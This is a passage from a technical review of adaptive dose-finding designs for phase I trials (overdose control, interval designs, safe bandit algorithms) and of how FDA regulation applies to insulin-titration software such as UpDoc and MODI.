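Learning this quickly can be dangerous. In an example from *A web tool for designing and conducting phase I trials*, after two patients tolerate the lowest dose, the model already estimates that the third level is closest to a 25 percent target. The software recommends the second level instead, because a separate restriction stops the trial from skipping a dose.

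### Limiting the chance of an overdose

Babb, Rogatko and Zacks (1998) built caution into the choice itself. Their method, escalation with overdose control, picks the dose at which

P(dose is above the maximum tolerated dose, given the data) = α

If a trial has only a few fixed doses, researchers can give the highest one whose probability of being an overdose is below a limit, α. *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* (2020) describes a trial of the lung cancer drug ceritinib in which researchers chose the largest dose with less than a 25 percent probability of a toxicity rate above 33 percent. Pfizer's *A phase 1 study of PF-07260437*, a trial in breast, ovarian and endometrial cancer, also used a 25 percent limit.

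Tighiouart and Rogatko show that α also sets how heavily the method weighs overdoses relative to underdoses. The method minimizes an expected loss in which each milligram too much counts (1 − α) ÷ α times as heavily as each milligram too little. When α is 25 percent, an overdose counts three times as heavily as an underdose of the same size, and when α is 5 percent, 19 times.

### Printing the decisions in advance

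Liu and Yuan (2015) proposed the Bayesian optimal interval design, which is nearly as simple to run as 3+3. It compares the observed toxicity rate at the current dose with two fixed cutoffs. For a target of 25 percent, the usual cutoffs are 19.7 and 29.8 percent. The trial moves up a dose if the rate is below the lower cutoff, moves down if it is above the upper one, and otherwise stays at the current dose. Liu and Yuan derived the cutoffs by minimizing the chance of a wrong move when the true rate is well below, at or well above the target. Doctors can print the whole decision table before the first patient enrolls.

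### The same three patients under four designs

Suppose a trial has doses of 10, 20, 30 and 40 mg, and researchers consider three kinds of drug possible.

| Kind of drug | Probability before the trial | Toxicity at 10 mg | 20 mg | 30 mg | 40 mg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 40% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Moderate | 40% | 8% | 15% | 25% | 40% |
| Severe | 20% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 75% |

A dose counts as an overdose if its toxicity rate is above 33 percent. At 20 mg, only the severe drug exceeds that rate, so the chance of an overdose is 20 percent. This is below the 25 percent limit, so the dose is allowed.

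Three patients take 20 mg and one has a toxic reaction. The probability of that result, 3p(1 − p)², is 0.135 for the mild drug, 0.325 for the moderate one and 0.432 for the severe one. Bayes' rule weights each by its starting probability:

P(severe) = 0.2 × 0.432 ÷ (0.4 × 0.135 + 0.4 × 0.325 + 0.2 × 0.432) = 32%

That is above the limit, so the next patients get 10 mg. The table shows what each design would do. Continual reassessment and the interval design both use a target of 25 percent.

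| Toxic reactions in three patients at 20 mg | 3+3 | Continual reassessment | Interval design | Chance that 20 mg is an overdose | Overdose control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 mg | 30 mg | 30 mg | 7% | 30 mg |
| 1 | 20 mg | 20 mg | 10 mg | 32% | 10 mg |
| 2 | 10 mg | 20 mg | 10 mg | 69% | 10 mg |

After one reaction, continual reassessment estimates an average toxicity of 21 percent at 20 mg. That looks acceptable against a target of 25 percent, but the average does not show the one-in-three chance that the drug is severe. After two reactions, the estimate rises to 32 percent, which is still closer to the target than the 16 percent at 10 mg, so the basic method repeats the 20 mg dose. Real trials usually add stopping rules to prevent such repeats.

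The lower dose may be temporary. If the next cohort of three patients tolerates 10 mg, the chance that the drug is severe falls to 23 percent and overdose control allows 20 mg again, so only that cohort receives the weaker dose.

The limit is meaningful only if the starting probabilities are reasonable. *Determining doses for backfill cohorts based on patient-reported outcome* uses a standard model that treats each dose separately. If the model starts by treating every toxicity rate as equally likely, the chance that a dose's rate exceeds one third is 67 percent before the trial, so a 25 percent limit would forbid even the first dose. After one reaction in six patients, the chance is still 26 percent. The limit would then rule out giving that dose again, whereas the 3+3 design would move to a higher one.

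### What happened when researchers relaxed the limit

Tighiouart and Rogatko report a trial of the cancer drug R115777 in which doses could range from 60 to 600 mg per square meter of body surface. The researchers started with α at 30 percent, because they knew little, and raised it gradually to 50 percent. After 33 patients, the recommended next dose was 328 mg per square meter. The 95 percent interval for the maximum tolerated dose ran from 160.5 to 536.1, so even after a trial of ordinary size, the upper limit was more than three times the lower.

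Raising α during a trial can raise the dose right after a toxic reaction. Statisticians call a design *coherent* if it never does this and never lowers the dose right after a patient tolerates the drug. Tighiouart and Rogatko prove that overdose control is coherent when α is fixed. But suppose α starts at 30 percent and the estimated maximum tolerated dose is 300 mg with a standard deviation of 100 mg, which gives a dose of 248 mg. The patient has a toxic reaction, and the estimate drops to 290 mg with a standard deviation of 95 mg. If α increases to 40 percent at the same time, the next dose rises to 266 mg. *Incoherent dose-escalation in phase I trials using the escalation with overdose control* examines escalations of this sort. A rule against raising the dose right after a toxic reaction would prevent them.

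### Why optimism is awkward

Bandit researchers brought the principle of optimism with them to dose finding. UCB, a standard upper-confidence algorithm, scores each dose by

observed response rate + √(c × ln(n) ÷ s)

where n is the number of patients so far, s is the number who took that dose, and c controls how much the algorithm explores. Say c is 2 and 20 patients have taken part. Twelve took dose 3 and seven of them improved, so its score is 0.58 + 0.71 = 1.29. One patient took dose 6, the highest, and did not improve. Its score is 0 + 2.45, so the next patient gets dose 6. In advertising this is sensible, because one bad result proves little. Here the algorithm favors the highest dose precisely because so few people have taken it, and it ignores whether that one patient was harmed.

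Shen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning for Dose Allocation in Adaptive Clinical Trials with Safety Constraints*, add a toxicity limit. Their algorithm, SEEDA (Safe Efficacy Exploration Dose Allocation), aims to

maximize the expected number of patients who improve

subject to P(average toxicity in the trial ≤ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

It estimates toxicity with the same kind of one-parameter curve as continual reassessment, removes doses that look too toxic, and applies the UCB score to the rest. Shen and colleagues prove that the expected number of patients on doses above the limit stays below a constant, however long the trial runs.

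The protection is weaker than it sounds. The limit applies to the trial's average, so mild doses for some patients can offset dangerous ones for others. SEEDA also tests safety optimistically. It keeps a dose if

(initial guess)^(â + margin) ≤ θ

where â is the estimated power. A larger power gives a lower toxicity, so the formula uses the most favorable plausible value. With â = 1, a margin of 0.3 and a limit of 35 percent, a dose with a guess of 40 percent comes out at 30 and stays in. A cautious version would subtract the margin. It would put that dose at 53 percent and exclude it, along with the dose guessed at 30 percent.

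The main simulation used six doses with true toxicity rates of 1, 5, 15, 20, 45 and 60 percent and a toxicity limit of 35 percent. The response rate was 10 percent at dose 1, 35 percent at dose 2 and 60 percent at dose 3 and above, so dose 3 was best. SEEDA-Plateau, a second version of SEEDA, assumes that the benefit rises with dose and then levels off.

| Design | Recommended dose 3 | Recommended a dose over the limit | Patients given a dose over the limit |
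|---|---|---|---|
| SEEDA | 47.2% | 4.4% | 17.2% |
| SEEDA-Plateau | 86.6% | 0% | 15.9% |
| UCB | 54.0% | 3.2% | 45.0% |
| Thompson sampling | 44.6% | 8.0% | 45.9% |
| Continual reassessment | 0% | 66.2% | 63.0% |
| 3+3 | 12.0% | 68.0% | 22.6% |

The safety rule cut exposure to overly toxic doses by well over half compared with ordinary bandits. The comparison with the older designs is less convincing. Continual reassessment is designed to pick the dose with a toxicity rate closest to 35 percent, which is dose 5, at 45 percent, rather than dose 4, at 20 percent, and it usually did. By the formula for 3+3 above, a standard trial would get past dose 5 only about 13 percent of the time, so the simulated version can't have been the rule hospitals use. Each trial also had 300 cohorts of three patients, or 900 people, far more than a phase I trial enrolls.

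SEEDA begins by giving every dose once, including the most toxic. Chien, Bruinsma and colleagues (2024) write in *Safe Exploration in Dose Finding Clinical Trials with Heterogeneous Participants* that a method with such a start "cannot be used in practice". They are right about first-in-human trials, which escalate doses specifically to avoid starting this way.

### How many patients the question needs

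Garivier, Ménard and Rossi (2017), in *Thresholding Bandit for Dose-ranging*, leave safety aside and ask how many patients any method needs to find the dose whose toxicity is closest to a target. Knowing that toxicity rises with dose can greatly reduce this number. In one of their tests, with six doses, the same algorithm needed an average of 483 observations with this knowledge and 3,913 without it. In another, where the target lay almost midway between the toxicities of two doses, the average fell only from 3,064 to 2,959.

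Their formula for two doses shows why. If toxicity rises with dose and outcomes have variance σ², the expected number of patients is at least

1.76 × 8σ² ÷ (2θ − p₁ − p₂)²

for a 10 percent risk of choosing wrongly. Take doses 4 and 5 from the SEEDA simulation, with toxicity rates of 20 and 45 percent and a target of 35. Treating the yes-or-no outcomes as roughly normal with a variance of 0.2, the trial needs about 1,100 patients to tell which is closer.

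Finding the highest dose *below* the target is much easier, because the trial only has to establish whether each dose is above or below 35 percent. The corresponding formula shows that about 100 patients are enough in the ideal case. Garivier and colleagues treat this question as a variant and say that practitioners don't seem to give it priority. Practitioners should prioritize it, because it is also the safer question. But even 100 patients is more than most phase I trials have, so these trials must rely on prior assumptions or accept a high risk of error.

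A follow-up, *Threshold-Based Optimal Arm Selection in Monotonic Bandits* (2025), derives limits on regret that depend only on the options next to the threshold. It does not prove that its algorithms reach those limits, and its simulations run for a million rounds.

### When patients differ in known ways

A drug may be more toxic for women than for men at the same dose. A trial that enrolls mostly men and ignores sex can recommend a dose too high for women. To avoid this, *Contextual Constrained Learning for Dose-Finding Clinical Trials* (2020) presents C3T, an algorithm that looks for a separate dose for each group.

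Chien and colleagues do the same with Gaussian processes in SAFE-T (Safe Allocation for Exploration of Treatments). Their model shares information between groups without assuming that they respond alike. The first few patients take the lowest dose. After that, a group can move up only one new level at a time, and only to a dose that satisfies

estimated toxicity + ν × uncertainty ≤ limit

on the model's internal scale. The multiplier ν grows with the number of patients, so that the guarantee covers the whole trial. With 51 patients, three of them on the lowest dose, and a 5 percent risk that any later dose is over the limit, ν is about 3.1. A 25 percent overdose limit corresponds to a multiplier of only 0.67. SAFE-T first explores upward, then favors doses that seem to work, and stops early if it repeatedly finds no safe dose.

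Across 18 simulated scenarios with 51 patients each, SAFE-T was best or nearly best in 16 at avoiding safety violations and in 16 at minimizing the error in its final recommendation. The 3+3 rule violated the safety limit less often than SAFE-T in some scenarios but generally chose worse doses. When one group of patients was more sensitive to the drug, 3+3 and continual reassessment gave that group unsafe doses far more often than the other group. SAFE-T kept the rate of unsafe doses low and similar in both groups.

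Its theorem assumes that the true toxicity curves come from the model's own prior, and a trial can't test that assumption. Even if the guarantee holds, a dose that causes toxic reactions in 30 percent of patients would pass a 33 percent limit, and about 15 of 51 patients given that dose would have toxic reactions.

### Measuring toxicity on a scale

A yes-or-no outcome treats a patient who barely tolerated the drug like one who felt nothing. Lee (2026), in *Learning the Maximum Tolerated Dose for Continuous Toxicity via Monotone Bayesian Trees*, uses a continuous toxicity score Y instead, with a reaction counting as dose-limiting when Y reaches a threshold η. If the average score at dose x is f(x) and scores scatter in a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then

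P(toxic reaction at x) = Φ((f(x) − η) ÷ σ)

where Φ gives the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a point. In Lee's simulations η is 3, σ is 0.1 and the tolerated rate is 10 percent, so the average score must stay below 3 − 1.28 × 0.1 = 2.87. This is the same reasoning that raised the lowest acceptable expected glucose from 70 to 105.

Lee models f with Bayesian trees, which add up many small step functions, and keeps the fitted curve from falling as the dose rises. One version (mBART) builds this constraint into the model, and the other (iBART) corrects the curves afterward. Lee then chooses the dose by overdose control with α at 5 percent. Each simulated trial had 45 patients in cohorts of three. The dose started at 6, could rise by at most 3.5 per cohort, and could not go down. The true maximum tolerated dose was 50. The table gives the average number of toxic reactions per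 trial and the average error of the final dose for four of the seven curves Lee tested.

| True curve | Straight-line model | Three-parameter curve | iBART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.34 reactions, 1.2% error | 0.20, 1.8% | 0.03, 4.0% |
| Piecewise linear | 3.86, 10.0% | 3.86, 10.0% | 2.02, 3.0% |
| Exponential | 5.67, 10.0% | 3.97, 2.2% | 0.72, 1.1% |
| Square root | 0.00, 20.1% | 0.11, 6.9% | 0.03, 9.5% |

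The trees did best where toxicity rose suddenly, which is where a wrong model is most dangerous. The simpler models were more accurate when toxicity roughly followed the shape they assumed.

The errors of exactly 10 percent occurred when trials reached the highest dose the protocol allowed. After 14 increases of 3.5, that dose is 55, which is 10 percent above 50. The straight-line model led to this dose on two of these curves, despite a nominal 5 percent limit on the chance of overdosing. Overdose control didn't prevent this because it relied on a wrong curve, but the cap on each step kept the error from growing further.

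A cap can also keep a trial from reaching its target. With 30 patients instead of 45, the highest reachable dose is 37.5, so the error is at least 25 percent regardless of the model. Researchers have to choose the step size, the number of patients and the starting dose together.

### Present patients and future ones

Suppose a bolder design causes two extra toxic reactions among 30 trial patients but raises the chance of finding the right dose from 50 to 60 percent. If the wrong dose causes toxic reactions in 5 more people per 100 than the right dose, and 10,000 people later take the drug, the bolder design prevents 50 toxic reactions on average. A simple count favors the bolder design, but the two trial patients it harms would get nothing in return.

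Bartroff and Lai (2011), in *Incorporating Individual and Collective Ethics into Phase I Cancer Trial Designs*, combine both interests in one formula. Their design minimizes the current dose's risk to the current patient plus a second term for the collective risk. Someone still has to decide how much weight to give the second term. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (2020) reports a reviewer's suggestion that the balance should first be set on ethical grounds and that statisticians should then find the most efficient design for it.

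The older methods also prioritize either treating trial patients or learning about doses. *Continual Reassessment and Related Dose-Finding Designs* (2010) requires that trial patients get the dose that currently looks best. This respects the patient, but it can leave a trial with little information about neighboring doses. Chien and colleagues also point out that many participants wrongly believe the main purpose of a trial is to improve their own health. Honest consent is therefore more important when a design uses part of their treatment to gather information.

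Titration mostly avoids this conflict because the person who takes a risk at breakfast today can benefit from it the next morning. The conflict returns if a company pools its users' data to improve doses for others.

### From the highest tolerable dose to the best one

Looking for the maximum tolerated dose makes sense if a higher dose always brings more benefit. This assumption is reasonable for traditional chemotherapy, which kills dividing cells. But newer targeted drugs often reach their full effect at a lower dose, and raising the dose further only adds side effects.

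The FDA's cancer center started Project Optimus in 2021 to change this habit. The agency's guidance *Optimizing the Dosage of Human Prescription Drugs and Biological Products for the Treatment of Oncologic Diseases* (2024) recommends that companies compare several dosages before approval, preferably by randomly assigning patients to them.

Comparing doses this way requires a score that weighs benefit against harm. Chien and colleagues use

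U = 1 − [(p_T ÷ τ_T)^q + ((1 − p_E) ÷ (1 − τ_E))^q]^(1/q)

Here p_T and p_E are the rates of toxicity and response, τ_T is the highest acceptable toxicity rate, τ_E is the lowest acceptable response rate, and q sets the trade-off between toxicity and response. The next table applies this formula to four doses from the SEEDA simulation, with τ_T at 35 percent, τ_E at 40 percent and q at 2.

| Dose | Toxicity | Response | Score |
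|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 35% | −0.09 |
| 3 | 15% | 60% | 0.21 |
| 4 | 20% | 60% | 0.12 |
| 5 | 45% | 60% | −0.45 |

Dose 4 is the highest dose within the toxicity limit, but dose 3 works just as well and harms fewer people, so the best dose is now in the middle of the range.

A randomized trial would need about 900 patients per dose to reliably detect the difference between 15 and 20 percent toxicity. The FDA's guidance doesn't ask for comparisons large enough to prove one dose superior. Companies will have to choose between close doses partly on judgment, using drug levels in the blood, milder side effects and how many patients need a dose reduction.

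### What titration can borrow

Dose-finding trials are most useful to titration as a starting point. Their data show how steeply toxicity rises with dose across patients and which low doses nearly everyone tolerates, and a developer can use both to choose the prior and the initial safe set.

Coherence also applies directly to adjusting a single patient's dose. With insulin, a rule against lowering the dose after a high reading, unless something else explains the reading, would have kept ESCADA from giving 6.6 units to a patient who needed 7.9. Step caps and stopping rules also apply, and Lee's simulations are a good reason to use them even when an algorithm comes with a theorem.

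The overdose limit needs to be much stricter for insulin than for cancer drugs. A cancer trial may accept a dose that harms a quarter of patients, because the disease is fatal and each patient takes the risk for only a few cycles. Someone who injects insulin a thousand times a year could not tolerate a rate near that. A limit for insulin might allow a dose only if there is at most a 5 percent chance that its risk of causing glucose below 54 mg/dl exceeds 0.1 percent.

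The trial's statistics are harder to apply to a single patient. Dose-finding designs usually treat each result as independent, since it comes from a new person with none of the drug in their body. Successive doses in one patient overlap, and ignoring this leads to wrong conclusions about their effects, as in the example of daily increases that overshot. A group's toxicity rate also can't show that a dose is safe for an individual. If 20 percent of patients have a toxic reaction at 40 mg, every patient may have a one-in-five risk each time, or one in five may react every time and the rest never. Only repeated doses in the same patient can distinguish these possibilities.

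Norris wants trials to collect that information. His protocols rework the 3+3 rule so that patients can enroll one at a time and doctors can adjust a patient's dose during the trial. So far he has shown in a basic simulation that such a trial is feasible.

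## What do clinicians and regulators require of software that adjusts a dose?

A proof that every dose is safe would not be enough to bring dosing software into a clinic. Clinicians also need to know what the software does when a sensor fails, who can stop it, and how to find out later why a patient received a particular dose. The table lists nine common requirements and a formal version of each, where z is the context, d the dose, G the patient's actual glucose and f the response curve.

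| Requirement | Formal version | Does the learning theory cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute dose cap | d ≤ d_max | Yes, but the cap may exclude the best dose |
| Limit on change per step | Increase for the same kind of meal ≤ Δ | Partly |
| Pause after a low reading | If G < 70, no increase until someone has reviewed it | No |
| Safe behavior on bad data | If z is missing or implausible, use a fallback | No, the theorems take z as correct |
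| Exclusion of unsuitable patients | f must satisfy the theorem's assumptions | It assumes this and cannot test it |
| Stop and override | A person can replace d or switch the software off | Partly |
| Advice a clinician can check | The same history always gives the same dose, with a reason | Partly |
| Record of every decision | Store z, d, the outcome and the model's state | No |
| Tests with real users | The dose taken equals the dose recommended | It assumes this |

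### Limits on the dose

The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) is guidance for devices that measure something in the patient and adjust treatment automatically. It suggests upper and lower limits on the drug delivered, a limit on how fast delivery changes, and a limit on the total over time, including drug the body has not yet responded to. For insulin, the last of these would be

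new dose + insulin still active ≤ M

With M at 9 units and 2 units still active, the patient could take at most 7.

A cap does not weaken ESCADA's safety theorem, because the algorithm still chooses among certified doses, but a cap can keep the patient from reaching the target. In the earlier example, 7 units brought glucose to 148 mg/dl, and the patient needed 7.9 units to reach the target. A cap of 7.5 units would leave glucose at 128 mg/dl and add 15.5 mg/dl to the regret at every such breakfast. The FDA recommends that a device alert the user when it has been at its maximum for longer than expected without reaching its goal. A clinician can then decide whether to raise the cap.

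Mealtime software needs a cap that depends on the meal. From a starting glucose of 150, the calculator recommends 9 units for our patient's 80 g dinner and 3 units for a 20 g snack. A single cap that allows the dinner dose would also allow 9 units before the snack, which is 6 too many.

The step limit also has to compare doses for similar meals, since going from 9 units at dinner to 3 at a snack is not a change in treatment. ESCADA's Lipschitz check does not limit how much the dose changes between similar meals. Once the certified doses range from 6.5 to 8.1 units, the algorithm can move from one end of that range to the other at the next similar meal.

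The limit should apply only to increases. When the earlier patient became more sensitive to insulin, 7 units brought glucose down to 40. If the software could lower the dose by only half a unit a day, the next day's 6.5 units would still bring it to 65.

Insulin pumps offer a precedent for pausing after a low reading. The FDA's *Product Classification* includes a type of controller that suspends insulin at a set glucose threshold and later resumes it. In February 2026 the agency cleared Medtronic's Predictive Low Glucose Technology (FDA, *510(k) Clearance Letter*, 2026). Because nobody can take back an injection, the pause for injected insulin has to apply to later doses, whereas a pump can stop partway through.

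Such a rule responds to what happened without relying on the model, so it still works when the model is wrong. ESCADA has no equivalent, since it never removes a dose it has certified. False alarms would be rare. If true glucose is 95 mg/dl and meter errors have a standard deviation of 9 mg/dl, about one reading in 370 falls below 70 mg/dl, or one every four months at three readings a day.

### Bad data and unsuitable patients

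The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) is the US rule for software that calculates insulin doses and commands a pump to deliver them. It requires makers to show that treatment stays safe when the controller loses contact with the sensor or pump, and that the controller operates safely when it receives data outside the specified bounds. Insulet's Omnipod 5 pump meets the first requirement with a restricted mode. According to the device summary on Innolitics, the patient gets no more than the preprogrammed basal insulin after 20 minutes without sensor data.

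Mealtime injections need a different fallback, because a dose of zero is unsafe. If only the glucose reading is missing, the software can cover the carbohydrate and leave out the correction. For our patient's 60 g breakfast, that means 6 units, which should return glucose to its starting level by the calculator's arithmetic. This is safe if the starting glucose was in range and the settings are right. If the carbohydrate amount is missing, no comparable dose exists, and the software has to prompt for it.

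The FDA also recommends "entrance criteria", the information a device must have before automated treatment begins. For insulin, these could include a recent glucose reading and a list of doses taken in the last few hours.

No test can confirm that a new patient meets the theorems' assumptions, so clinicians exclude groups in whom the assumptions or the evidence look weak. Under the 2022 rule, the label must prominently list any group for whom the controller is known to be unsafe, and must advise against use in children unless data show that they can use it safely. In the ESCADA simulations, only the virtual children had low readings with the untuned calculator, which supports that caution. A patient can also become unsuitable later, for example when their kidneys weaken, so the software needs criteria for stopping as well as for starting.

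### Keeping people in control

Patients and clinicians must be able to take over. The FDA's (2025) clearance record for Omnipod 5 describes a manual mode that turns the dosing algorithm off. A Gaussian process can learn from a dose that a person chose, provided the software records what the patient actually took. The FDA recommends that a device prompt the user to report any treatment given in the meantime before it resumes automatic operation. If our patient injects 2 units by hand and the software has no record of it, their glucose could end up 80 mg/dl too low after the next meal.

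Overrides can still mislead a learner. A patient who takes 5 units instead of 7 because they are about to go running may end up with a glucose of 110 mg/dl. Unless the software also records the run, it will treat 5 units as enough for that breakfast. Hospital records that omit the doctor's reasons cause the same problem.

A person who can overrule the software must also be able to tell when to do so. The guidance's list of automation hazards includes automation bias, the tendency to believe automated information without checking it, and people losing skills they no longer practice. A clinician can check a rule such as "add 2 units every 3 days" by hand, but not a dose calculated by a Gaussian process fitted to 90 meals.

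The software could instead show a prediction the clinician can check later, such as "7.4 units, expected reading 118 to 150". If each range is meant to contain the reading 95 percent of the time, about 3 of 60 readings should fall outside their ranges. If the ranges were accurate, there would be less than a 1 in 200 chance of nine or more falling outside, so a clinician who saw that many would have good reason to distrust the model.

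The software has to keep records that make a later investigation possible. The FDA requires automated insulin controllers to store the commands they issue, the confirmations they receive, malfunctions, alarms and lost connections. Learning software should also store its version, estimates and safe set at each dose. Without this information, an investigator could not tell why the same breakfast led to 7 units of insulin on Monday and 7.4 on Tuesday.

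The theorems also assume that patients enter their meals correctly and take the recommended dose. Makers check whether they do in human factors studies, where typical patients and clinicians carry out the critical tasks. The guidance notes that some errors appear only in real use, and recommends that makers who run clinical studies also collect data on how users respond to faults.

### The US rules for automated insulin controllers

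US law places medical devices in three classes. A new type of device starts in class III, which requires the most demanding review, and stays there unless the FDA reclassifies it. For most class II devices, the maker can use the 510(k) route, which requires showing that the product is substantially equivalent to a "predicate", a device already legally on sale. The FDA can also set "special controls" that every device of that type must meet.

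Tandem Diabetes Care asked the FDA to classify its Control-IQ software in July 2019. The agency put it in class II that December and published the rule, 21 CFR 862.1356, on March 14, 2022. Besides the requirements already described, the special controls include:

- clinical data that represent the intended patients and realistic situations
- data for each type of insulin, or a clinical reason why they are unnecessary
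- data collection after launch, if the FDA considers it necessary, to watch for rare harms
- a training plan for users and clinicians
- a label that describes the device's safety, including how often severe hypoglycemia occurred in the study

When Insulet sought clearance for its controller in type 2 diabetes, the FDA reviewed a 13-week study of 289 adults.

The rule repeatedly leaves the standard to what the FDA considers appropriate, and does not prescribe an algorithm, a theorem or a maximum rate of hypoglycemia. The agency therefore judges the risk, written as δ in earlier formulas, case by case and mainly from clinical evidence. It does not treat clearance as proof that harm cannot happen. When it authorized the first such controller, it warned that wrong calculations and delayed insulin could still occur, MobiHealthNews reported.

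The nonbinding 2023 guidance on closed-loop devices recommends testing them under the worst foreseeable conditions, including differences between patients and changes within one patient. It gives no specific recommendations for machine learning, but makers who use machine learning should describe the model, how they trained it and how well the training patients represent the intended ones. That advice suits a model trained before release better than an algorithm that gets most of its data from the patient it is treating.

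These special controls do not apply to software that only advises a patient on injections, because it does not command a pump. According to Innolitics' *21 CFR 862.1358*, a separate rule covers software that uses glucose data to recommend changes in insulin therapy. But the FDA lists UpDoc, an app for adjusting insulin, under a regulation named for lung-function calculators.

### Permission to change the software later

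A maker that significantly changes a cleared device normally has to submit it to the FDA again. According to the FDA's *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024), a law enacted on December 29, 2022 created an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The maker describes future changes in this plan, which the FDA reviews together with the device.

The FDA's current guidance for AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dated August 18, 2025, recommends that a plan cover the planned changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their impact. In *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain that the maker can then release each change the plan covers without a new marketing application, and that the guidance sets out when a change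 still requires one.

Healthcare Dive reported that, under an earlier version of the guidance, makers should state whether updates will be automatic or manual, and whether they will be the same for every device or differ between clinics or patients. The 2025 version also covers models that update automatically, according to StarFish Medical, a device development company. US policy can therefore allow software that changes its own rule, but the maker has to describe the changes precisely enough for the FDA to judge them beforehand.

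Makers of insulin software already use these plans. Diabeloop (2026) announced in January that the FDA had cleared its automated insulin algorithm along with such a plan.

### UpDoc: the clinician writes the rule

The FDA cleared UpDoc on December 23, 2025, and the company announced the clearance on June 25, 2026, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*. The company describes its software as the first cleared medical software in which a large language model talks to patients. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* shows that the software has very little freedom over the dose.

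UpDoc is for adults with type 2 diabetes, and the summary rules out use in type 1. A clinician chooses the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose targets and the adjustment rule, along with instructions for low and high readings. Patients report their glucose, meals, symptoms and doses by voice, by text or through a connected device. Software then calculates

next dose = min(maximum dose, rule(current dose, recent readings, target))

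In learning-theory terms, the clinician supplies the initial safe dose, the target, the cap and the rule. The software does not need to estimate the patient's response curve or to explore.

The language model handles only the conversation, not the dose calculation, but it can still cause harm. For example, a rule might add 2 units when the average of three fasting readings is above 130 mg/dl. If the patient's readings are 95, 100 and 115 but the software records the last as 215, the average rises from 103 to 137. The rule then raises the dose of a patient who needs no increase, even though the calculation is correct. The clinician's step limit keeps the error to 2 units.

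UpDoc's user studies satisfied the FDA that patients and clinicians could operate it safely, but the summary doesn't include the number of participants or an error rate for the conversation. In slides on generative AI, the FDA says such devices may need special controls, including a plan for monitoring their performance after launch.

The "Clinical Studies" section of the summary reads "Not applicable". The FDA compared UpDoc with d-Nav, an insulin-dosing system already on the market, and found that the two had the same intended use. This is a normal use of the 510(k) route, and defensible if UpDoc only carries out a treatment plan that a clinician could have given on paper. But the clearance does not show that patients who use UpDoc have better glucose control or fewer low readings, and the software will follow a poor rule if the clinician enters one.

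### What UpDoc may change without asking again

The summary refers to six categories of change in UpDoc's plan but lists five: default values and clinical definitions, insulin products, new dosing features, the user interface, and ways of entering data. Every change must keep the insulin logic deterministic and leave the core clinical decisions as they are. Every automated test must pass, and data from a new source must exactly match values entered by hand.

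Even a change to a default value can alter how often patients receive too much insulin, although the dosing logic remains deterministic. For example, the plan lets UpDoc change how many glucose readings it averages. For a patient whose true fasting glucose is 125 mg/dl and whose readings have a standard deviation of 15, under the same rule of raising the dose above 130, the chance of an unnecessary increase is 37 percent with one reading, 28 percent with an average of three and 21 percent with an average of six.

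The plan also allows UpDoc to add carbohydrate counting and corrections before meals. UpDoc would then use the dose calculator's arithmetic and, like the calculator, depend on correct settings. The validation steps are expert review, technical checks and, where the risk justifies it, user tests. If a patient's true ratio is 15 g per unit but the calculator is set to 10, the software would still pass every test because its arithmetic would be correct. Measurements from patients would reveal the error, so UpDoc should collect them before releasing this feature widely.

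### MODI: the software takes over the settings

The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli startup develops injection-based diabetes app, receives FDA clearance* reported on September 28, 2026 that the FDA had cleared MODI, a prescription app from the Israeli company DreaMed Diabetes that sends insulin recommendations to the patient's phone. A physician does not have to configure the initial settings or approve each adjustment.

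Pennic (2026), in *FDA Clears DreaMed MODI*, adds that the app is for adults with type 2 diabetes who inject basal insulin, with or without mealtime insulin. It uses readings from a continuous glucose sensor and the patient's log of injections. In a March release, before the clearance, DreaMed (2026) said that patients would get recommendations directly, without depending on a clinician's. At the time, the company described the product as being for type 1 diabetes too, so the clearance is narrower than the original aim.

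| Decision | UpDoc | MODI |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Clinician prescribes | Clinician prescribes |
| Dosing settings | Clinician chooses | No clinician setup required |
| Each later change | Software follows the clinician's rule | Software recommends, with no clinician approval required |
| Cleared for type 1 diabetes | No | No |

The Jerusalem Post calls MODI the first cleared technology to bring continuous dose adjustment by algorithm to people who inject insulin. The maker of d-Nav had already made a similar claim, that its app was the first to adjust doses for all types of insulin regimen and advise the patient directly (quoted in Caffrey, 2019, *FDA Clears Phone App for d-Nav Insulin Guidance Service*). MODI's more significant novelty is that it works without settings from a clinician, whereas UpDoc and d-Nav both work from a treatment plan that a clinician specifies.

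When clinicians do not choose the cap, the target or the acceptable risk, the maker has to. A mistake in the maker's settings can affect every user, not just one clinician's patients, so MODI needs stronger evidence from patients than UpDoc does. DreaMed's *Safety Evaluation of MODI, an Insulin Titration Algorithm, in Adults With Diabetes*, a 13-week trial with 102 participants, began in May 2026. Its main measure is time below 54 mg/dl. It is expected to finish in January 2027 (Syfrah, 2026), about three months after the clearance.

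Lawyers at McGuireWoods had predicted that clinical AI would probably remain a support tool for clinicians, partly because of state laws on the practice of medicine. MODI still needs a prescription, so a clinician remains responsible for deciding who uses it, but that clinician no longer reviews each decision it makes.

### Three meanings of "adaptive"

Companies call very different products adaptive, and the evidence a product needs depends on which meaning applies.

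| What happens | What stays fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The software feeds new data into a fixed rule | The rule and its settings | UpDoc |
| The software estimates the patient's characteristics and uses them in a fixed rule | The method of estimating and the rule | ESCADA |
| The rule itself changes | Only what the maker or regulator has fixed | A maker retrains the software on data from its users |

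Say our patient takes 7 units before a 60 g breakfast and ends at 150 mg/dl instead of 110. A fixed calculator recommends 7 units for the same inputs the next day. A calculator that estimates the carbohydrate ratio calculates that the dose was 1 unit short. If it gives the new reading half weight, it changes the ratio from 10 to about 9.2 g per unit and recommends 7.5 units. If the maker then finds that half weight changes the dose too much and reduces the weight to a quarter, the rule has changed, and the same history now leads to 7.25 units.

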